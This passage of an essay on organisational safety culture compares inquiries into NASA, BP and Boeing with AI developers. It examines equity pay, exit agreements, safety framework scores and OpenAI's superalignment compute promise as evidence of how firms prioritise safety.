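The safe flights were weak evidence that the risk was low, since even with a 2% chance of disaster on each flight, the first 25 would have a 60% chance of all returning. Managers at an AI developer might similarly waive an unfinished test for one release, see no harm, and treat waivers as normal when the next team asks for one.

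The Board also examined schedule pressure. NASA's leaders had committed to launching a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to that date. After foam hit a booster on a flight in October 2002, managers decided the shuttle could keep flying while engineers studied the problem. During Columbia's last flight, engineers asked for images of the damaged wing, but managers did not obtain them. The Board found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA should have asked for proof that it was safe.

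The Columbia Accident Investigation Board used documents and interviews to argue that the deadline influenced decisions, but no one can test what would have happened without it. Still, the countdown to the deadline fits Schein's view that staff learn priorities from what leaders measure. The Board recommended that an independent technical authority, with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule, decide on any exception to the technical requirements. This would directly reduce the conflict of interest.

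### Texas City and the wrong safety measure

In March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at all five of its US refineries.

The Baker Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. It concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. Injury rates can improve while process safety does not, because precautions such as handrails and hard hats reduce injuries but do not stop a tower from overflowing.

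The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion separately, found that the refinery's bonus scheme weighted costs much more heavily than safety, and measured safety by injury rates. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem therefore also applies within safety work. Managers who wanted to score well on safety had more reason to prevent sprained ankles than to replace an old instrument that might never matter.

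The Baker Panel found weaknesses at all five refineries, so its conclusions do not rest only on the one that exploded. But it did not examine other companies' refineries, some of which may have had the same weaknesses without a disaster.

The Texas City explosion is also a reason for caution about the meta-analysis by Christian and colleagues, because many of its studies used the kind of injury figures that misled BP. A good safety climate may reduce common injuries but do little to prevent an explosion.

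Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that a model's benchmark scores for safety or fairness describe only one component and do not establish that the whole system is safe once people use it. A developer could reward staff for reducing rude answers, which are common and easy to count, while neglecting security against a theft that would happen only once.

### Boeing and the gap between managers' and employees' accounts

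Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Kroll and colleagues describe how business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem in the aircraft. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe. But the subsystem worked differently in the MAX, and pilots were not told about key differences. An AI developer would take a similar risk if it relied on an old model's test results for a new model that could do more, or that could act on a user's computer.

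After the crashes, Congress required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, to convene an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture. The panel reviewed company documents and surveys and interviewed more than 250 people. Its February 2024 report described a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Managers said the company was committed to safety, but many employees did not understand how its new safety procedures applied to them, and some doubted that they could report problems without retaliation.

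The FAA lets some Boeing employees check the company's designs on its behalf. Boeing had changed how these employees were managed to protect them from interference, but the panel found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the order in which staff would be furloughed. An engineer who knew this could reasonably doubt a promise that she was free to object.

In March 2024, two months after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, Boeing changed its bonuses. Safety and quality measures would determine 60% of the annual bonus score in its commercial aircraft business, where financial results had previously determined about 75%. In October 2025 the FAA allowed Boeing to build more 737s each month, which suggests that the regulator saw improvement. The effect of the new bonuses is hard to isolate, because in 2024 the FAA also limited 737 production and increased its inspections,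 and Boeing replaced its chief executive.

What such a scheme rewards matters as much as the percentage. A bonus for fewer recorded defects gives workers a reason to stop recording them, as Edmondson's study would suggest. Rewarding workers for finding defects before an aircraft leaves the factory would be less likely to discourage recording.

### Three objections to the inquiries

Investigators already know the outcome and rarely study companies that escaped an accident, so they may blame habits that are common everywhere. Suppose 80 of 100 companies work under tight deadlines and accidents happen at random. An inquiry into five accidents would, on average, find tight deadlines in four of them, even though the deadlines had no effect. The Boeing panel is less open to this objection than the Columbia Board because it assessed how a company currently worked rather than reconstructing one fatal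 decision.

"Culture" can also become a circular explanation when people infer from an accident that an organisation had a bad safety culture, then use that culture to explain the accident. Henriqson and colleagues, in *The constitution and effects of safety culture as an object*, attribute the rise of the concept partly to a political need to explain large organisational accidents.

Circular explanations based on culture can lead companies to the wrong remedy. Norway's petroleum regulations have required a good health, safety and environment culture since 2001. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015) warns that investigators who use culture as an explanation may stop looking for causes too early. When investigators blamed widespread rule-breaking on a poor culture, companies may have responded with campaigns to enforce the rules. These campaigns would not help a crew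 that skipped a procedure because it lacked the time to finish it.

One way to avoid circular reasoning is to measure safety culture before an accident. Researchers surveyed the safety culture of Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, in 2003, the year before it had a serious gas blowout. In *Assessing safety culture*, Stian Antonsen compared their results with two investigations of the blowout. The survey had shown a good culture, but the investigators found serious failings.

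The survey may have missed a bad culture, because employees could have answered honestly about their own supervisors without seeing the problems in how engineers planned work on the well. Another possibility is that the investigators judged ordinary habits to be serious failings because they knew about the blowout. Each explanation gives a reason to doubt one of the two methods. Evidence from one platform can't establish which explanation is right, though both probably contributed.

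According to World Oil (2008), safety-critical work on the platform had become part of a culture of optimising business performance, which led to the loss of control. But a survey that found the crew skilled and committed would have been partly right, because about 35 people stayed behind, worked out what was happening, and stopped the blowout. They broke several safety regulations to do it, including by restoring the main power.

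Interviews can catch some of what questionnaires miss. Rolfsen's *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* reports differences between interview and questionnaire results in a 2010 study of a railway organisation, and argues that questionnaires alone are not enough. The organisation worked hard to correct its problems, but a 2011 follow-up suggested that the corrections suffered from the same organisational shortcomings they were meant to fix.

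### How far nuclear and aviation practice transfers to AI

David Robinson and others have called for AI developers to work with the care expected in nuclear power. Kroll and colleagues argue more generally that AI is not so new that safety work must start from scratch. They see familiar warning signs in the technology industry, including constant time pressure, weak internal controls and cultures in which nobody wants to hear bad news. They set aside speculative dangers from future AI, so their argument is strongest for harms that resemble those of existing systems.

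Protected reporting seems to transfer well from aviation to AI development. Since 1976, American pilots and other aviation staff have been able to report safety problems to a system that NASA runs for the FAA. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally does not penalise people for accidental violations that they report promptly. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. The system works partly because NASA neither employs nor regulates the people who send the reports. AI developers could set up a similar system without first agreeing on how dangerous their models are. But some of their teams may be so small that managers could tell who wrote a report even without a name.

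An AI developer could also adopt the kind of independent technical authority that the Columbia Board recommended. Someone whose pay and budget do not depend on the product launch would decide whether a test can be skipped. That person would need enough technical knowledge to dispute the product team's claims.

The nuclear industry's system of peer review is harder for AI developers to copy. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each one. Its ratings affect what operators pay for insurance. Nuclear operators have little to lose by showing one another how they run a reactor, while an AI developer's methods may be its main advantage over its rivals. A developer would more easily accept outside assessors who do not work for a competitor.

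The biggest difference between these industries and AI development is how much experts know about safe limits. A reactor has written limits on temperature and pressure, based on decades of physics and operating experience, so an inspector can usually tell when operators have exceeded one. Normalisation of deviance was visible at NASA because foam loss from the shuttle's fuel tank broke a written requirement. AI developers mostly write their own limits, in frontier safety frameworks, and can revise them as their models improve. A revision may reflect better knowledge, or it may be the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described. Outsiders could tell which more easily if developers recorded the evidence for each change before they knew which model it would affect.

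Airlines also learn from failures that are usually easy to see. When an aircraft crashes, investigators can recover the wreckage and flight recorders, and they usually find out what happened. Harm from an AI model can be diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, so a developer that waits for clear accidents before tightening its rules may learn much more slowly than an airline.

Safety questionnaires would need new questions for AI developers. One item in the climate scale that Zohar and Polachek used asks whether a supervisor insists on protective equipment even if it is uncomfortable, and people training models have no close equivalent to that equipment. A survey of AI staff could instead ask what their manager did the last time a safety test was unfinished on the planned launch day. This question would still measure enacted priorities in Zohar's sense, but researchers would have to find out whether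 the answers predict harm to outsiders.

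## Pay, equity and promotion at AI developers

An engineer at an AI developer who insists on finishing a safety test may risk far more money than a nurse or refinery worker who speaks up about safety. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of roughly 4,000. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for this figure and adds that stock-based pay equaled about 46% of the company's revenue.

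Shares can affect an engineer's behaviour in two ways. If her managers can take her shares away, she has a reason not to annoy them. While she holds the shares, she also gains when the price rises, which gives her a reason not to object to decisions that might raise it, even if nobody could punish her for objecting. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the other.

OpenAI's awards seem designed mainly to stop people leaving. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that Meta offered some senior AI researchers hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 and hired more than 20 people from OpenAI. OpenAI responded in August with one-time bonuses, some worth millions. Employees earn most share awards by staying, unlike the launch bonus in the multitask model, which pays for particular releases. Fore reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,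 held no shares in the company and received $76,001 in 2024. The company's share price therefore affected his wealth at most indirectly.

### The end of the wait for shares

Technology companies usually make new employees wait a year before any of their shares vest. OpenAI cut this wait to six months in April 2025 and ended it in December. xAI also shortened its wait in the summer of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, reportedly told staff that the December change was meant to encourage new employees to take risks. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025), described the aim as letting them do so "without fear of being let go" before they received their first shares. The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar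 with the matter.

In an invented example, a company promises a new engineer $6 million in shares over four years, or $125,000 a month. If she must stay six months to receive any shares and the company dismisses her after five, she leaves with none. Without that waiting period, she keeps $625,000 worth.

This is close to the pay arrangement that Manso's model supports, because she loses less money if she fails early. But she keeps the $625,000 whatever the reason for her dismissal. She may have spent five months on a training method that did not work, which cost only the company money. Or she may have refused to approve a launch before a test was finished, or skipped the test and exposed the public to danger. Early vesting reduces her financial loss in all three cases, so its effect on safety depends on which of these behaviors her managers and colleagues encourage.

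How much the new rule protects her also depends on her other job offers. If she could not find similar pay elsewhere, dismissal would still cost her the remaining $5.375 million, and the rule would remove only about a tenth of her loss. If a rival would match her pay, the five months of shares would be most of her loss, so the rule would protect her almost completely. A rival may be more willing to hire someone whose experiment failed than someone who delayed a launch.

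After six months, early vesting makes no difference to what a new employee keeps if she is dismissed. New employees rarely decide whether a model is ready for release, so early vesting probably affects what they propose and object to more than it directly affects launches.

Simo's explanation may also be incomplete. The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking* links the change to competition for researchers, and a company that only wanted to recruit faster could have made the same change. To measure the policy's effect on risk-taking, OpenAI could compare people hired shortly before and after the change. If the later group proposed more unusual projects, recorded more objections and had no more trouble with releases, the policy would have encouraged useful risks.

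### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Until that year, people who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, risked losing equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. The New York Times put the value of his equity at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

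Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad powers to cancel former employees' equity or exclude them from share sales. His signature shows that the provision had passed through the company's normal approvals, but it does not prove that he knew about it, because an executive can sign a document without absorbing every clause.

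OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from their promise not to criticise it unless the promise was mutual. The company had never used its power to cancel equity, but it would have had no need to if the threat kept everyone quiet.

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's staff agreements. They alleged that the agreements required employees to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's permission before speaking to regulators. California has since passed a law, in force from January 2026, that bars frontier developers from using contracts to prevent certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities. The law does not give staff a general right to criticise their employer in public.

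A private company also controls when its employees can sell or donate their shares. Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) describes staff frustration with a donation programme that opened in November 2025, about 18 months late, and gave employees little time to decide. The delay may have had nothing to do with criticism, since OpenAI had just completed a restructuring that eased earlier restrictions. But an employee who needs the company's permission to sell may hesitate to criticise it, even when her contract allows her to.

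### What Anthropic's employees hold

A stock-market listing weakens that dependence because employees can eventually sell to anyone. Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The company had about 5,300 employees, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. At the offer price of $83 a share, employees' combined stake was worth an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*.

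The average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds, and estimates of the distribution differ. Hill, a marketplace for private companies' shares, estimated that 96% of employees held more than $1 million and about 600 held more than $100 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that roughly 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million in vested equity. Sacra counted only vested equity and assumed a lower company valuation, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Both firms relied on models because the prospectus does not list what each employee owns.

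Much of this wealth is in stock options, but most of the options no longer reward gambling as convex pay can. Their average strike price was $2.91, so at a share price of $83, an option with that strike price is worth $80.09 if exercised. If the share price halved, the option would be worth $38.59, a fall of 52%. The employee would lose proportionally about as much as a shareholder.

On 30 September, Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which $73 billion had vested. An employee who resigns in protest can normally keep the vested part, so many staff could afford to leave. The unvested $46 billion gives them a reason to stay. Vested wealth makes an employee less afraid of dismissal, but she still loses money if her objection delays a popular model and the share price falls. A 5% fall would reduce a $44 million stake by $2.2 million.

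Selling shares would reduce that interest, but Anthropic limits how quickly employees can sell. They could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company announces its 2026 annual results. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that after that, most must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, price and date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between adopting a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic requires 60 days for many employees.

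These plans are meant to prevent insider trading and let executives speak more openly to staff. They could also affect safety. If an engineer discovers a serious flaw in a model and has no sales already scheduled, she cannot sell her shares before the public finds out, so she has a financial reason to get the flaw fixed. If the flaw would be hard to fix, she also has a reason to hope nobody outside the company hears about it.

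Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that if staff make safety decisions that hurt profits, the share price will react and investors may press the company to change course. He also thinks the founders and employees could together override the independent trust that elects most of Anthropic's board. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, expects the new wealth to raise "egos and sense of stakes". Both made these predictions within days of the listing, before anyone could have observed a change in behaviour.

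### Promises to give the money away

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The pledges are not binding, and each founder planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the offering, as Mint (2026) reports. A later fall in the share price is unlikely to affect how a founder with that much money lives. The models of pay assume that people want more money, so they probably predict less about such a founder than about an employee whose first shares have just vested.

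Many employees have made pledges too. Those hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged. Employees hired later can pledge up to a quarter, which the company matches one for one, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's contribution could reach about $53 billion.

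Employees who pledge their shares to charity may still care about the share price. Suppose an early employee pledges shares worth $10 million and the company adds another $30 million in shares. If the price falls by 10% before the charity sells, her chosen cause loses $4 million. An employee who badly wants to fund malaria treatment may therefore care more about the share price than a colleague who plans to buy a house. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with donations. Some of the organisations best placed to criticise Anthropic could then depend on gifts that are worth more when its share price rises.

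The pledge removes one selfish motive, and a donor who thinks a release would endanger many people can weigh that danger against the good her gift would do. But people weighing a large sum against an uncertain danger easily persuade themselves that the danger is small.

### What executives' awards depend on

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received about $18 million in 2025, including $654,167 in salary. Most of the rest was shares and options. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports from the prospectus that his 2025 share award depends on time and on the listing going ahead. In 2026 the board promised more shares to him and to Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* (2026) reports that some of these depend on their staying at the company and some on the listing. According to Financial Express, the finance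 chief's contract sets the same two conditions for his 2026 share award.

None of these reported conditions concerns safety. Before the shares were listed, the listing condition could have encouraged or discouraged caution, because either a public safety failure or a long pause in releases that slowed revenue might have delayed the offering. Now that the shares trade, the remaining conditions mostly reward employees for staying.

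A safety condition on annual pay would hardly matter to the founders, who each hold a stake worth more than $20 billion. If a tenth of Amodei's 2025 pay had depended on safety, $1.8 million would have been at risk, and a 0.01% change in the share price would have moved his wealth by more than that. Such a condition might influence hired executives with smaller stakes, and staff would learn from it what the board wanted to measure.

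### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Since 2024, some people who work on AI safety have proposed that developers pay cash instead of equity to the staff who judge whether a model is safe to build or release. These staff usually own shares. For example, OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, to lead its work on AI risks, at $555,000 a year plus equity, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. The experiment by Cole and colleagues is a reason to worry about this arrangement, because loan officers rated the same loans as safer when their pay encouraged them to approve loans.

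A shortage of cash, which some cite as the reason young companies pay in equity, does not fully explain why they pay evaluators this way. A company can sell shares to investors and pay its evaluators with the proceeds, and evaluators are only a small part of the staff. At OpenAI's average stock award per employee in 2025, replacing the awards of 100 evaluators with cash would have cost $150 million, or 2.5% of the company's spending on stock-based pay.

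Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares makes good ones harder to attract, because they miss out on the gains their colleagues make. International Business Times' *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) reports that Anthropic bought shares from current and former employees and other holders at $25.91 each in April 2026. Seven months later, the offer price was $83. If an evaluator had taken $1 million in cash in April, a colleague who kept $1 million in shares would have had $3.2 million by then. A company could pay evaluators more to compensate, but it would have to guess how much, and the best researchers might still prefer a job with shares.

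The company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator, because many engineers contribute to a safety test and people move between safety and product teams. An experienced employee who becomes an evaluator keeps her old shares, so changing only her future pay would leave most of her conflict of interest in place. Anthropic could ask her to sell those shares on a fixed schedule, though its own limits on share sales would slow this down.

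Evaluators who own shares would lose money in a scandal, which is why some people think evaluators should own them. But shares give evaluators no financial reason to guard against harm that the company never pays for.

Paying evaluators in cash achieves little if a manager with $100 million in shares can dismiss them or ignore their reports. The proposal therefore seems worth adopting for the few people who sign off the most serious tests, provided that they are also protected from dismissal and that someone without a large stake hears their objections. No developer appears to have tested whether cash-paid evaluators reach different conclusions.

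Anthropic already applies a version of this idea to its trust. It describes the trustees as "financially disinterested" and pays the trust's chair a fixed annual fee. From 2027, by contrast, the company's outside directors will receive $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock. Two of them make up the board's safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names them as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The sums are probably too small to sway people this wealthy, but paying them in stock reflects the usual belief that directors should think like shareholders, which is an odd principle for a committee that oversees risks to everyone else.

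### Bonuses for safety

Kelly Stonelake worked at Meta for 15 years until it dismissed her in 2024, and she has since sued the company. She proposed at its annual meeting in May 2026 that senior executives' pay be tied to improvements in child safety. "Executives are paid for growth, and they deliver growth," she said. LBC's *Link senior tech executive pay to online safety, says former Meta employee* reports that about 97% of the vote went against the proposal.

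Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controls about three-fifths of the votes, so the result is weaker evidence of ordinary investors' views than it seems. If he voted all his shares against the proposal, the 3% in favour amounted to nearly 8% of the remaining votes, which is still a heavy defeat.

Investors who care about children could have opposed the proposal because child safety is hard to measure. If bonuses depended on the number of complaints, executives could raise their pay by making it harder to complain. An independent survey of children's experiences would be harder to manipulate, although executives could still neglect anything it didn't cover.

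Microsoft, which trains its own AI models, has come closer to Stonelake's idea. In May 2024, after serious intrusions into its systems, it said that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security. Later that year it made security part of every employee's performance review. Both changes cover computer security, which would help prevent the theft of a model but not the company's release of a dangerous one. Published accounts of pay at OpenAI and Anthropic mention no bonus that depends on a safety measure.

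### Who gets promoted

Promotions are harder to study than share awards because companies seldom publish the reasons for them. *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) is one of the few detailed accounts. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote it after about a year at the company. In his experience, people became leaders mainly by having good ideas and carrying them out, and skill at presentations or office politics mattered less than at other companies. Staff could start projects without waiting for permission, and his team launched Codex seven weeks after writing its first code.

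These criteria need not disadvantage safety staff, because creating a new safety test can count as having a good idea and carrying it out. Their successes are harder to see, however. French-Owen also wrote that more people worked on safety than outsiders might suppose, mostly on practical problems such as abuse and self-harm. He worked on a product team and did not report whether delaying a release had helped or hurt anyone's career.

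Michael Lynch, a software engineer who left Google in 2018, described a clearer conflict. A promotion committee turned him down because it could not see what his work had achieved, and much of that work was fixing bugs and adding tests to an old system. He then began to choose projects by how they would look to the committee. His account closely fits the multitask problem, but it comes from one disappointed former employee and concerns ordinary software, several years before Google released Gemini.

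In July 2026, OpenAI promoted Mia Glaese, its head of alignment (research on making AI systems do what people intend), to vice president of research and safety, putting her in charge of the company's safety teams. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, who had risen from safety analyst to head of safety systems in three years, was leaving after the same reorganisation. Staff could have concluded from Glaese's promotion that safety research leads to power, or from Heidecke's departure that running safety separately from research does not, but two cases are too few to show what the company usually rewards.

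Companies can also use performance reviews to disguise punishment. More than 20 current and former executives from the British operations of large technology companies contributed to a 2026 report by Inside Track, a non-profit group. According to LBC, they allege that companies often put employees who raise safety concerns on performance plans, then remove them for poor work or in a round of redundancies. If this happens at AI developers, an employee's personnel file would record poor performance but not the objection. An investigator could check for this by comparing each objector's ratings before and after the objection with those of teammates who stayed silent.

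## Leaders' statements set against compute, staff and releases

Outsiders rarely see an AI developer's bonuses or promotion decisions, but they can see when it releases a model. Its leaders also sometimes announce how much compute or how many staff they will give to safety work. Outsiders can compare these announcements with what the company did next, although most of the evidence comes from the company itself or from former employees.

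### Scores for written promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025 and later revised, grades developers' written promises. Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on every criterion. A framework that did not mention a practice scored 0%, and one that gave decent information but left important gaps scored 50%. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may". Two researchers initially scored the frameworks, and two others checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

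| Developer | Overall score | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |

The scores are low partly because SaferAI took its criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their practices. But the companies could score much higher by copying one another. A framework that combined the best promise any of them has made on each criterion would score 54% overall and 75% for risk governance.

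One criterion covers practices that build a risk culture, but the scores are weak evidence for comparing companies' cultures. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower. NVIDIA, the chip maker, scored highest, with 75%, for promising to make risk awareness part of engineers' daily work, interview engineering teams about early warning signs and hold regular safety drills. Anthropic scored 50% for requiring regular information security training, and xAI scored 50% partly for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

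The researchers separately scored protection for staff who speak up. Anthropic got 90%, while OpenAI got 25% because it mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise protection from retaliation. NVIDIA's 75% is therefore a score for one set of promises, not for its culture.

SaferAI's researchers read only the frameworks, not the reports that companies publish on individual models, and they did not examine what happens inside the companies. They acknowledge that a company with careful habits and a vague framework could score below a careless company with a detailed one. xAI, for example, had promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. The researchers also could not tell whether a promised process was any good. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third in the study with 24%.

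Scoring documents is still useful, because outsiders can later hold a company to a precise promise. But companies can rewrite their promises. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outside experts test its safeguards. It gave no clear justification, so outsiders could not tell whether it had learned something or lowered its standards.

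Anthropic made a similar change. In September 2023 it promised to define AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) by the time its models reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that when the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, its policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests for ASL-4 that it had originally promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024, and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. That explanation is partly reasonable, since nobody in 2023 knew much about testing such models. But an employee who joined because of the original promise could not have known which parts of it would last. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally and published its reasons at length, which made that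 change easier to judge.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google's leaders were at first cautious in both their statements and their decisions. In 2021 the company announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, but did not open it to the public. The Wall Street Journal later reported that two Google researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had pressed the company to release their chatbot publicly, and that executives refused because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, a chatbot company.

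OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later, according to CNBC, Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told a staff meeting that Google had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation. Damage to its reputation would hurt Google itself, so its restraint is weaker evidence of concern for outsiders than it looks. A company that holds back a product to protect its reputation may release it once waiting seems more dangerous to the business.

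Google's leaders soon declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*. In January 2023 the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take and create a faster route through its fairness reviews. The company announced its chatbot, Bard, in February and opened it to users in March. Bloomberg then reported that staff who assessed Bard's risks thought it was not ready, and that the head of their group overruled them. She replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch.

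Google's leaders changed what they said and what they did at about the same time. An employee who heard "recalibrate" and then watched Bard's launch would have learned the new priority from both. In 2024 Google agreed a deal, reportedly worth $2.7 billion, that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought Shazeer back. On Schein's account, staff who knew why he had left could take his return as a sign of who had won the argument, although Google may simply have wanted an exceptional researcher.

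*AI Roundup 147* mentions that Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think, a more powerful mode of its model, in December 2025 only after delays for safety evaluations. One release doesn't show how Google usually decides, but it is a reason not to say the company has abandoned caution entirely.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team's job was to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people, and it aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work.

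Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* Leike's public criticism that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved Leike's team and said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research.

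Later that month, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One source said nobody had ever made clear how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year for four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end. In 2026 the New Yorker reported that people who had worked on or closely with the team estimated it got 1% to 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips.

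These accounts agree with one another and with what Leike said under his own name. However, they come mainly from people who were unhappy with the company, and OpenAI has not published the figures that would settle the matter. OpenAI could also argue that it had not technically broken its commitment, because most of the compute could have come late in the four-year period and less than a year had passed when the team ended. But closing the team so early makes it very unlikely that OpenAI intended to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year.

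Fortune (2024) reported that by late August 2024 eight other safety researchers had also left OpenAI, including John Schulman, one of its founders. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign the company's exit agreement, estimated that its staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Not every departure was necessarily a protest. Schulman, who moved to Anthropic, said that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving, and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in it.

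OpenAI also reorganised its smaller safety-related teams. In October 2024 it closed a team that advised on readiness for advanced AI when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left. In February 2026 it dissolved the Mission Alignment team, formed in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. The six or seven members moved to other teams, and Achiam became the company's "chief futurist". OpenAI described the change as routine reorganisation and said the team's job had been to help staff and the public understand the company's mission. If so, closing the team took little away from technical safety work, despite the word "alignment" in its name. But it removed a group that was supposed to ask whether the company was still following its mission, and OpenAI had already closed several teams with a similar purpose.

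Altman has moved resources quickly on other occasions. In December 2025 he declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, which was losing ground to Google's Gemini. *AI Roundup 147* reports daily calls, temporary transfers between teams, and delays to plans for advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant. The superalignment team, by contrast, reportedly went ten months without getting the compute it was promised. The two cases are not perfectly comparable, because chips were scarce in 2023 and staff are easier to move than chips. Still, the code red gives some idea of how OpenAI behaves when its chief executive treats something as urgent.

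### Does iterative deployment guarantee failures?

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its frontier-model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. After resigning, he published the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic in October 2026.

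He mainly criticized iterative deployment. He wrote that the method had served OpenAI well but that by its nature it "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He added that the failures were growing in scale as the systems became more capable. He wanted AI developers to add several layers of protection and plan slowly, so that an ordinary human mistake could not cause a disaster.

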